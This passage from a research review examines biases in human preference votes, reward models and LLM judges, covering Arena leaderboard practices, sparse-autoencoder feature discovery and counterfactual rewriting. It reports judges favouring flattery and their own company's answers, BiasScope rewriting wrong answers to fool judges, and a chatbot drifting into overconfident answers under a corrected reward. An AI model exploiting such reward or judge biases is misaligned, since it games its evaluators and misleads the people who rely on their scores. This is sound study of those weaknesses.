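Real differences between variants increase the spread. Two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in internal tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097. In a simulation with variants of different strengths, the best of 20 scored about 50 points above a single entry. The paper's summary gives a larger gain of about 100 points from ten variants. If a developer releases the variant people like best, users get a more popular model, so only some of the gain is misleading. The part of the score due to luck is misleading in any case, and the whole score is misleading if the developer releases a different model.

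Access to Arena's data may help developers too. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test that uses Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. The researchers recommended that Arena publish every score, cap the number of private variants and sample models more evenly. Many of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They began the study after finding that one of those models appeared in relatively few battles. They disclose this interest, and others can repeat the test with identical copies.

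Nobody outside Meta knows how it chose the experimental version of Maverick. But a developer that tests dozens of variants on voters can end up with a chatty, heavily formatted model without intending to, because selecting by votes favours whatever traits voters reward.

### Checking the labels against people

All of these findings depend on a language model's labels. To check those labels, two Feedback Forensics researchers labelled 101 Arena comparisons on ten traits without seeing the model's labels. The table shows how often two labellers picked the same answer when both judged the trait relevant.

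| Trait | The two people | Gemini 2.5 Flash and the people's combined label |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 89% | 95% |
| More structured formatting | 92% | 89% |
| More confident statements | 67% | 84% |
| More factually correct | 90% | 64% |

The combined label leaves out cases where the two people picked opposite answers, which makes it easier to match. For confidence, the people often disagreed, so no labelling model could be reliably right. For correctness, the people agreed with each other, but Gemini often disagreed with them. GPT-5-mini matched their combined label 96% of the time when it labelled each pair three times and all three labels had to agree, but Findeis and colleagues chose Gemini because it was cheaper.

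Gemini's mistakes about correctness probably weren't random. If its labels were right 64% of the time and its errors were unrelated to the votes, kappa for correctness could be at most 0.28, even if voters always chose the more correct answer, but the measured value was 0.35. This fits the earlier suspicion that Gemini mistook confidence and good organisation for correctness, as voters may also have done. The check is too small to prove this, since correctness was relevant in only about 30% of Arena pairs, but it gives good reason to distrust the figure of 0.11.

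People also found it hard to say whether a trait was relevant at all. For politeness and confidence, the two labellers agreed on this only slightly more often than they would by chance. Relevance is half of the strength measure, so scores for vague traits depend heavily on how large a difference must be before the labelling model marks the trait as relevant.

As a second check, Findeis and colleagues relabelled the comparisons between GPT-4o and the ten newer models with a different labelling model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The two labelling models usually agreed on the direction of a difference, and did so 95.5% of the time when both found a significant effect. But some scores differed substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as more polite than GPT-4o (0.47), while Claude rated it as less polite (−0.22). GPT-5.1 Chat's score for casual language was 0.03 with one labelling model and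 0.63 with the other.

Self-preference could explain part of the disagreement about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not all of it, because the two labelling models also gave GPT-5 Chat opposite scores for politeness. To isolate self-preference, Findeis and colleagues subtracted the average disagreement about GPT models from the disagreement about each labelling model's own family. The remaining effect averaged only about 0.02 because positive and negative values on different traits cancelled out. On a single trait, its size was typically about 0.1 and at most 0.54. The researchers recommend confirming any difference between model families with a labelling model from another company.

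### Traits that the proposing model misses

A better labelling model doesn't help with a trait that was never proposed. Dunlap and colleagues tested for such gaps using answers from people and from ChatGPT, whose differences 200 annotators had already described. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, including ChatGPT's formal tone and longer answers. The two it missed were that ChatGPT interprets questions literally and that it sometimes invents facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to the model that proposes the traits, because GPT models have these weaknesses themselves. A model that can't tell invented facts from real ones is unlikely to propose that difference as a trait people react to.

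The proposed traits also vary from run to run. Findeis and colleagues ran VibeCheck and Inverse Constitutional AI on 1,000 MultiPref pairs, once with expert choices and once with non-expert ones. Neither tool produced any trait with the same name in both runs, which makes it hard to say how the two groups differ. The searches did find traits missing from the fixed list of 40, such as completeness, level of detail and technical complexity.

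VibeCheck and Feedback Forensics can give different results even when they measure the same traits. When both used the same labelling model to measure ten traits on expert choices, the results had the same sign for eight traits, but not for verbosity and conciseness. Feedback Forensics gave verbosity a strength of 0.23, and VibeCheck gave it practically zero. Researchers can measure verbosity without a language model by using a program to count words, but they cannot check most traits this way.

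Rare biases are especially easy to miss. Inverse Constitutional AI's 10% threshold removes principles that apply to few pairs, and a prejudice against a particular group might affect only a few conversations. Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of social or cultural bias in their constitutions, but they warn against treating this as evidence that the data are free of it. They also note that very different constitutions can explain the same choices equally well, so a principle may predict votes even if no voter used it.

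Researchers can ask LLM judges for new verdicts as well as study existing ones. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a method that alters answers to introduce known biases, which leads the judge to make more mistakes. A second model reads the judge's explanations of those mistakes and names other biases that may have caused them. A later step tests whether each one affects the judge's verdicts. This test matters because judges can defend choices they never made, as Wu's experiments showed. The list of candidates still depends on which biases the second model identifies. Sparse autoencoders can avoid this limit because they learn a list of features from the text before any model describes them, and researchers have compared them directly with the methods described here.

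## Finding unknown biases with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to represent a long list of numbers as a few active features out of a fixed set. Researchers don't specify in advance what the features should mean. Most use these networks to study the inner workings of language models, but in October 2025 Movva and colleagues applied them to preference data. Their method, WIMHF (short for *What's In My Human Feedback?*), learns how the paired answers in a dataset tend to differ and then checks which of these differences predict the votes. WIMHF still uses a language model to put each difference into words, but not to choose which differences to look for.

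### One pair, step by step

In one conversation from Community Alignment, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event. One answer recommends timeless pieces such as a black tuxedo. The other puts sustainability first and suggests renting an outfit or buying one second-hand. The annotator chose the tuxedo. Movva and colleagues process such pairs in six steps:

1. An embedding model, which gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers.
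2. A program subtracts one list from the other. Whatever the answers share, such as the subject of formal clothes, largely cancels out.
3. The autoencoder converts the difference into 32 numbers, one per feature, and sets all but the largest to zero. About four remain active per pair. It then tries to rebuild the 1,536 differences from those few numbers, and training makes the rebuilt version as accurate as possible.
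4. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. It repeats this with other pairs until there are five candidate descriptions.
5. GPT-5-mini reads 300 new pairs and marks which answer fits each description better, if either does. The program keeps the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drops the feature if the correlation could easily be due to chance.
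6. A logistic regression estimates how the feature relates to the vote between answers of equal length.

The sign of a feature shows which answer has more of the trait. If the tuxedo answer comes first, the sustainability feature should be negative for this pair. Training also pushes the first eight features to reconstruct the difference without the other 24, so those eight tend to capture broad distinctions and the rest tend to capture finer ones.

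The regression in step 6 is

P(first answer wins) = logistic(*α* + *βz* + *γℓ*),

where *z* is the feature's value, *ℓ* is the difference in word count and *α* is a constant. To report an effect in plain terms, Movva and colleagues replace *z* with its sign and calculate how much the first answer's win rate changes when it has more of the trait instead of less. Since the order of the answers is random, the 34-point penalty for sustainability described earlier means that the answer emphasising it wins about 33% of such pairs and its rival about 67%.

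The votes are first used in step 6. Before paying any annotators, a developer can therefore run the first five steps and see which preferences the answers would make it possible to measure.

### How much the features explain

If the features capture what voters respond to, they should predict the votes. Movva and colleagues measure this with AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen winner a higher score than a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Averaged over five datasets, the features reached an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data.

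| Dataset | Reward model | Full embedding | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
| HH | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 |

The features achieve 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on Anthropic's HH data. The full embedding also does poorly on HH, so most of that loss occurs before the autoencoder. The reward model's input includes the prompt, while WIMHF's embeddings cover only the answers, and this difference may matter more for HH than for the other datasets.

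A second check compared the features with the explanations that some of Community Alignment's annotators wrote for their choices. In 5,000 cases, GPT-5 found that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the response pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. Matching ignored direction, so an explanation praising a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The test therefore shows that the features often concern things annotators had noticed, but it doesn't show that the method correctly identified what they liked.

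Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 features that predicted votes. By the median rating, all 47 were clear enough to apply and 41 would help someone understand what people prefer.

The autoencoder is important for getting readable features. Movva and colleagues replaced it with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Every pair has some value on every principal component, so each component tends to mix several traits. On average, 4.9 of 32 components had a description that passed the check in step 5, compared with 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features.

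That check is fairly easy to pass, however, because with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The average across all the autoencoder's features was 0.33, so a typical description accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in its feature. Some of the unexplained variation is unavoidable, because GPT-5-mini's marks have only three possible values. Still, Movva and colleagues advise treating a description as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of values before drawing conclusions.

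### What Arena's voters reward

For Arena, 22 features had adequate descriptions, and seven of those predicted the vote. These are the five with the largest effects.

| Trait of the answer | Share of pairs where it is active | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | 16% | −31 points |
| Cautious, noncommittal framing | 22% | −21 points |
| Markdown headings, lists and bold type | 45% | +19 points |
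| No sexual or intimate roleplay | 9% | −14 points |
| Generic one-sentence refusal | 4% | −8 points |

In WIMHF's regression, the more formatted of two equally long answers wins about 60% of the time. Arena's own 2024 regression suggested a much weaker preference, in which an extra standard deviation of lists, headers and bold type together would give a win rate of only about 52%. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the gap is also likely to reflect that Arena's regression estimates each language model's strength, while WIMHF's leaves out which models wrote the answers. If better models use more Markdown, WIMHF's regression attributes to Markdown some of the effect of their other qualities.

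Answers carry traces of the model that wrote them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that reward models trained on PRISM preferred the answers of some language models to others, in much the same order as people did, without seeing the language models' names. An autoencoder feature could pick up the same traces.

The refusal feature is broader than its description. It is active in 16% of pairs, but Movva and colleagues' LLM judge found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. The feature probably also includes evasive answers that voters tolerate better, which may help explain why the effect looks milder here than in Feedback Forensics. Voters there chose the refusal only about one time in eight, while a loss of 31 points corresponds to about one time in three. Refusals also tend to be short, so holding length constant may attribute part of their unpopularity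 to length.

In the pairs with the highest values of this feature, one answer declines a request for sexual, violent or otherwise objectionable material and the other supplies it. Voters almost always chose the answer that supplied it. The preference for sexual content remained when Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain these votes.

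### Preferences that reverse between datasets

The autoencoder learns a separate list of features for each dataset, so the lists can't be compared line by line. To see whether people in different settings want the same things, Movva and colleagues chose traits general enough to appear in any dataset and had GPT-5-mini label them in 10,000 pairs from each. The first three rows of the table come from this test. The last row compares similar features that the autoencoders learned separately.

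| Trait | Favoured in | Disfavoured in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke instead of advice | Arena, Reddit | HH |
| Informal, expressive tone | Arena, Reddit | HH, PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing a harmful request | HH, PKU-SafeRLHF | Arena |

These reversals may reflect differences in how the datasets were collected rather than in the groups' tastes. The Reddit data consist of comments by people, and the preferred comment is the one with at least twice as many upvotes. A joke may win many upvotes without helping the person who asked the question. Some of HH's annotators were told to judge harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF is a dataset about safety, whereas Arena asks visitors which answer fits their needs.

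The reversals matter because developers often combine several preference datasets to train one model. If one dataset rewards refusals and another penalizes them, a model trained on both may learn neither preference, or a mixture that nobody intended.

People within one dataset disagree too. In Community Alignment, writing an answer in paragraphs instead of lists lowers its win rate by 48 points, the largest penalty in the dataset. But when Movva and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each annotator, they found that this preference varied more than any other and estimated that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A reward model trained on everyone's votes would serve those people badly. Letting this one coefficient vary by person improved prediction by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations, a small gain that requires little data.

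The preference against sustainability also varied with annotators' politics and country, so their attitudes to the subject seem to play some part. Most of the effect may still come from irrelevant advice, as the fashion example suggests.

### Comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI

Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from WIMHF with the top ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses a language model to propose rules that might explain people's choices. They counted how many of each predicted the vote after controlling for length, first in separate regressions and then in one regression containing all 20.

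| Dataset | WIMHF, separate | Inverse Constitutional AI, separate | WIMHF, joint | Inverse Constitutional AI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

WIMHF found more than Inverse Constitutional AI on four of the five datasets, and its features were more specific. On Arena, none of Inverse Constitutional AI's ten principles covered Markdown or unsafe content. But that method can find a preference for formatting, since Findeis and colleagues' larger search of 400 candidates included numbered lists. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Inverse Constitutional AI's principles held up better than WIMHF's features in the joint regression. Each method contributed something the other missed, so a researcher looking for unknown biases has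 good reason to run both.

The comparison also favours WIMHF. For WIMHF's features, the regression uses the autoencoder's numerical values, while for the principles it uses a language model's judgements of which answer better fits the wording. A feature can therefore predict votes through information that its description doesn't mention. The comparison would be fairer if a language model also judged which answer better fits each of WIMHF's descriptions.

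### Do the same features appear again?

An unexpected feature is more convincing if it appears again in a second run. Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis of HH with a different random starting point, then with a different embedding model, and matched each feature to the most similar one in the new run. Many of the matches they show are close. For example, "refuses to provide insulting or harmful content" was matched to a feature about refusing content that is harmful, offensive or against policy. Others are looser, such as a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful act that was matched to one about brief answers without details. Nearest-neighbour matching always produces a match, even when no feature is similar, and the paper doesn't report how often the matching succeeded.

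Verhoeven and colleagues independently rebuilt the autoencoder for PRISM and Community Alignment and found it difficult to reproduce the published features, whichever embedding model or settings they used. Several of their features varied together and had nearly identical descriptions. To get more distinct features, they also trained the autoencoder to predict how easily a reward model learned each pair. Even then, the six best-described features for Community Alignment all concerned lists or prose.

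Their final list still contained several of the original findings, including sustainability, technological solutions and the contrast between lists and paragraphs, so the broad differences in that dataset seem to be real. A feature found in only one run deserves more caution, especially if its effect is surprising.

The number of features also matters. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found 24 distinct features when they allowed the usual 32, and 72 when they allowed 128. They chose the shorter list because the extra features did not improve prediction on average across the datasets. But a prejudice that affects a few conversations would hardly change that average, and it could easily be missing from the shorter list.

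### Relabelling votes

Because each feature has a value for every pair, WIMHF can identify the individual votes behind a preference. Movva and colleagues used this to change what a reward model learns from Arena. They swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature, so that the refusal became the preferred answer.

They then trained one reward model on the original votes and others on data with different numbers of swapped labels. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% with 1,000 swaps. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original votes had learned to favour unsafe answers. Scores on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

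The gain may overstate how well the reward model learned to recognise danger. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a search for misleading shortcuts in test data, found that apologetic refusals almost perfectly identify the preferred answer in RewardBench 2's safety questions. A reward model could score well by favouring apologies without considering the request, and training on 1,000 swapped refusals might teach it to do so. Testing the model on harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether it had become safer or just more likely to favour refusals.

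The same 1,000 swaps also changed a ranking that Movva and colleagues calculated from Arena votes. The scores of 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models with high scores tended to lose the most points, which suggests that they refused less often.

These shifts depend on the size of the sample. A model moves 50 points when its win rate changes by about seven percentage points. For 1,000 swaps to move 16 models that far, those models must have had fewer than about 2,000 battles each on average. The average model on Arena's text leaderboard of November 2026 has over 40,000 battles, so 1,000 swaps would barely change the leaderboard. Shifting scores there by a similar amount would require relabelling a similar share of the votes.

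Other papers try to correct the reward model instead of the votes. *SteerRM* (2026) uses autoencoder features to reduce formatting bias in existing reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains particular features to represent length, sycophancy, confidence and other chosen traits, because an ordinary autoencoder may not have a feature that corresponds to a given trait. This makes a known bias easier to target, but loses the open-ended search that makes WIMHF useful.

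### Who decides which votes to overrule

A company that trains a chatbot has good reason to remove or reverse votes that reward material it doesn't want the model to write. But readers take a public ranking as a report of what people preferred. Once the operator reverses votes, the ranking partly reflects the operator's own judgement.

That judgement is sometimes debatable. Movva and colleagues describe the pairs with the highest values as correct refusals of toxic requests. In one example, a user asks for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. One model wrote the scene as black comedy and the other refused because of the "implied harmful acts". Many publishers would print that scene, but other examples contain sexual material that far more operators would exclude. The feature gives both kinds a high value because it measures how the answers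 differ, not how much harm the request could do. The cut-off of 1,000 is also a choice that the data don't determine.

Another argument for overruling votes is that they may not express real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, cite decades of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion or formed one on the spot. They argue that researchers should check whether annotations measure genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. This is a serious worry for difficult questions about values, but someone who asks for an explicit story and votes for the model that wrote it is probably expressing a genuine preference. The case for overruling that vote rests on harm to others or on the operator's policy, and the operator should state which.

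Reversing a vote is also a stronger step than discarding it, which credits neither response. A reversed vote counts the refusal as a win, so it rewards a model for refusing even when the request was harmless. An operator could instead discard disputed votes, measure safety in a separate test, and publish the original ranking alongside the adjusted one.

### What LLM judges prefer

The same method can show where LLM judges differ from people. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) collected 27,734 pairs with existing human verdicts from Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment, then had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge every pair. Each judge agreed with the human verdict on 68% to 71% of pairs and with the other judges on about 82%, so the models share preferences that people don't.

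To find those preferences, they compared five ways of extracting 32 features:

- **Principal components** finds the main directions of variation in the differences between the answers' embeddings.
- **Autoencoder** uses the same design as WIMHF.
- **Autoencoder with selection** learns 128 features and keeps the 32 that best predict a judge's verdicts.
- **Supervised principal components** first trains a neural network to predict the verdicts, then analyses the network's internal numbers.
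- **Supervised autoencoder** applies an autoencoder to those same internal numbers.

The table shows how many features had a description that passed a check like WIMHF's, and how well each set predicted the verdicts. Ranges cover the three judges.

| Method | Features with a reliable description | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Autoencoder | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Autoencoder with selection | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
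| Supervised principal components | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Supervised autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The autoencoder produced more than four times as many readable features as principal components did and predicted the judges' verdicts almost as well. The supervised methods predicted far better but produced few readable features. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to complex relationships between the embeddings and the verdicts, which a simple regression misses. But only the supervised network also had the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. In either case, the 18 readable features leave out much of what determines the verdicts.

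Some of the judges' differences from people matched other researchers' findings. Claude and GPT-5.1 were less favourable than people to answers that fulfilled harmful requests, by about six percentage points of win rate. Claude was also the only judge to disfavour answers that expressed a personal view without mentioning the limits of AI.

Other differences were new. All three judges favoured answers built around concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over answers that accepted uncertainty, while people leaned slightly the other way. People were also at least seven points more favourable than the judges to answers that presented a situation as a chance for personal growth instead of dwelling on emotions and empathy. These traits are unlikely to appear on a checklist of suspected biases, which is the main argument for searching without one. Neither side is obviously wrong,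 though, because a judge that prefers concrete advice may be better or worse than the crowd, depending on the question.

The features can also suggest explanations for known biases. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Some of this apparent self-preference may be a disagreement about refusals, because the feature for harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't.

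### Legal and academic advice

Wedgwood and colleagues also examined 10,418 comparisons from two Reddit forums, one for legal advice and one for academics, with GPT-5.1 as the only judge. GPT-5.1 was more cautious than Reddit's users on legal questions. It was about 16 points more favourable to answers that clarified the facts or explained formal procedures instead of suggesting surveillance equipment or lawsuits. It showed a similar preference for detailed advice over just telling someone to call the police. It also strongly disfavoured automated replies with links to outside resources, which users rated highly. On academic questions, users preferred short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones.

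These results need checking because GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit's users only about 30% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Reddit's users may prefer the responses that GPT-5.1 rejects, but reversed labels would also turn 70% agreement, the rate in the general data, into 30%. Wedgwood and colleagues don't discuss why agreement fell below chance. Reading a few dozen pairs alongside their upvotes would show whether the labels are correct.

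### What the features leave out

Both studies removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as most mathematics and coding problems. On those questions, correctness may decide the vote, and an embedding is unlikely to show which answer is correct. The results don't cover a large part of what people ask chatbots, and the method can't detect whether voters reward confident mistakes. Both studies also removed non-English conversations, so they would miss a preference that appears only in Hindi or Spanish.

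The features describe the answers without the requests. An answer about renting clothes gets the same sustainability value whether the user asked for ethical fashion or for a tuxedo. A trait that people want in one context and reject in another may therefore seem to have no effect. Movva and colleagues tried including the prompt and found little benefit on average, but on HH, terms that combined the prompt with the answer raised the embedding's AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

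An autoencoder also cannot find a trait that never differs between paired answers, such as equal flattery from every model, because the subtraction removes it. To study such a trait, researchers have to produce answers that differ in it.

Even for traits that do vary, WIMHF finds only correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), came closer to a causal test, though on a reward model instead of people. It trained autoencoders on the internal activations of a reward model that had learned from HH, then switched off individual features and measured how the model's scores changed.

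Some of the features were crude. The reward model penalised web addresses and the phrase "I don't know", and it gave a correct answer a higher score if someone added "Thank you. No problem!" A reader then counted web addresses in HH and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected answer contained one, compared with 199 in which only the preferred answer did. The reward model probably learned the penalty from this imbalance, but the count doesn't show whether the annotators disliked the links themselves or the answers that happened to contain them.

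## Testing biases by changing the answers

A researcher can test whether annotators dislike links, or just the answers that contain them, by removing the link from an answer and seeing whether the verdict changes. The original and edited answers form a counterfactual pair, which should differ in only one trait. Such pairs can test any suspected bias, including biases involving features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Unlike a regression, they also hold constant the traits that nobody has measured, as long as the edit doesn't change them.

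Some edits can change only the feature being tested. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests several biases of LLM judges by attaching a short attribution to an answer, for instance to suggest prestige or popularity, and leaves the answer itself unchanged. A program can also remove bold type without changing any words. But making an answer longer, vaguer or more flattering requires new text, which researchers usually have a language model write.

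### What else a rewrite changes

Language models tend to change more of a text than they were asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, a trait that shouldn't matter, then told GPT-4o to change the opening and nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. The table shows a reward model's scores for one review.

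| Version | Begins with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes beginning with a vowel appear to lower the score by two points, but the difference comes from typos that the rewrite removed. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the rewrite to restore the original trait, then compare the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so the difference is zero, as it should be. As they added typos to more words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

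For an answer that has the trait, the estimated effect is

score(trait removed, then restored) − score(trait removed).

For an answer without the trait, it is

score(trait added) − score(trait added, then removed).

The average over all answers is the estimated effect of the trait. This estimate is correct if the rewriting model's side effects are the same, on average, whether it adds or removes the trait, and if they change the score by the same amount whether or not the trait is present.

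The first assumption is plausible for typos but doubtful for broader traits. A model that lengthens or shortens an answer may also add or drop facts. The two rewritten versions then differ in facts as well as length, but the method attributes the whole effect to length. Rewriting twice removes the effect of the model's general habits, but it can't separate two traits that always change together.

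In real reward models, a simple comparison of long and short answers showed much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may come largely from other differences between the long and short answers in the test data. They also found that a reward model built to correct an earlier model's biases, including length, had improved less than the simple comparison suggested and may have started to penalise complexity.

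### Sensitivity to any change of wording

Another problem is that a model may change its verdict after almost any edit, so a changed verdict may not be evidence of bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model they tested changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed almost as many, 14.1%, when they instead paraphrased one sentence without changing its meaning.

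They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied this to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. With the same comparison, they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

Random changes matter most in tests that count changed verdicts, such as the 12-bias test by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, because each one adds to the count. They tend to cancel out in an average of score differences, like the one Reber and colleagues use.

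### Five traits in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare models' preferences with people's on five traits: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. It used 100 questions per trait. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The flattery questions were generated to express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were about language-processing research.

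GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the trait, then rewrote that version to weaken the trait. Three people, four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the two rewritten versions.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Both reward models and people strongly favoured structure, with the reward models choosing the structured version 89.5% of the time. LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and slightly less for the reward models.

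Averaged over the five traits, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Part of that disagreement comes from noise in the human verdicts. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people choosing at random between the two answers would average 75%. The annotators scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery, though the option to answer "tie" lowers these scores somewhat. On those two traits, the majority verdict on any single pair is therefore close to arbitrary, and no model could match it reliably. The overall percentages are more trustworthy, and the gap on length is too large to be noise. Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 85.7%, but three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

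Some pairs also differ in more than the intended trait. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is ordinary prose. Since the reward models strongly favour structure, the list format may explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness. In the example of length, the longer answer also adds technical terms and a recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day. Double rewriting can't correct for these differences, because they appear in only one of the two versions.

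### How far the training data explain the preferences

All four reward models learned from the same preference dataset, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one answer was structured, annotators preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn to favour both traits from these labels.

The models seem to have exaggerated some of what they learned. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between an answer having more of a trait and being chosen averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. But for length, vagueness and flattery, the training labels showed about the same correlation as people's choices on the rewritten pairs, so the labels don't obviously explain why the models prefer long and vague answers.

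The reward models, however, chose jargon slightly less often than the training labels favored it, so they may have just reproduced those labels. The annotators in the experiment differed from both, perhaps because jargon is more irritating when the simpler version contains the same information. These comparisons are only suggestive. A direct test would train the same model twice, once on the original data and once on data without the imbalance.

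### Retraining on altered answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead gave the reward models extra training examples. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed a trait and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, so the model learned to choose the unchanged answer over one with the unwanted trait. They trained a separate version for each trait, with 500 to 1,000 altered pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

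| Trait | Change in preference for the trait | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the evidence of improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had not favoured structure or flattery more than people did, so there was no excess to remove. Because the added trait always belonged to the losing answer, training taught the models to mark it down even where people liked it. Scores on the general test RewardBench hardly changed.

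Training a chatbot with a corrected reward model can still cause problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward model and a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither change occurred without the penalty. When training can no longer raise the reward through length, it may do so through another trait that the reward model scores highly.

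Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish this outcome from a successful correction. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing these biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule it out. To do that, developers would have to train a chatbot with the corrected reward model and measure several traits in what it writes. The results in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* come from fixed pairs, so they do not rule it out either.

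### BiasScope

The same kind of rewriting can also help to find new biases. *BiasScope* uses one language model, the "teacher", to look for biases in an LLM judge. The search has six steps:

1. Start with a list of seven known biases, including length, authority and sentiment.
2. For each pair of answers in RewardBench, the teacher picks a bias from the list and rewrites the worse answer to exploit it.
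3. The judge compares the answers and explains its choices. The program keeps the cases it got wrong and asks it to explain its reasoning further, which tends to expose more errors.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases that might lie behind them, and merges duplicates.
5. To test each new bias, the teacher uses it to rewrite the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a separate set of 620 pairs with objectively correct verdicts. The bias joins the list if the judge's error rate rises.
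6. Repeat with the longer list, for up to four rounds.

The researchers tested seven small judges, with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher. The search kept between 14 biases (for Qwen3-8B) and 48 (for Qwen2.5-1.5B). On average, the rewritten answers raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points, and by 11.1 points on mathematics. These are some of the first-round results for Qwen3-8B.

| Bias used to rewrite the wrong answer | Judge's error rate |
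|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 36.7% |
| Elaboration | 46.8% |
| Educational value | 45.7% |
| Explanation | 45.1% |
| Length | 43.5% |
| Stereotypes | 37.5% |
| Moral licensing (good intentions as an excuse) | 37.1% |
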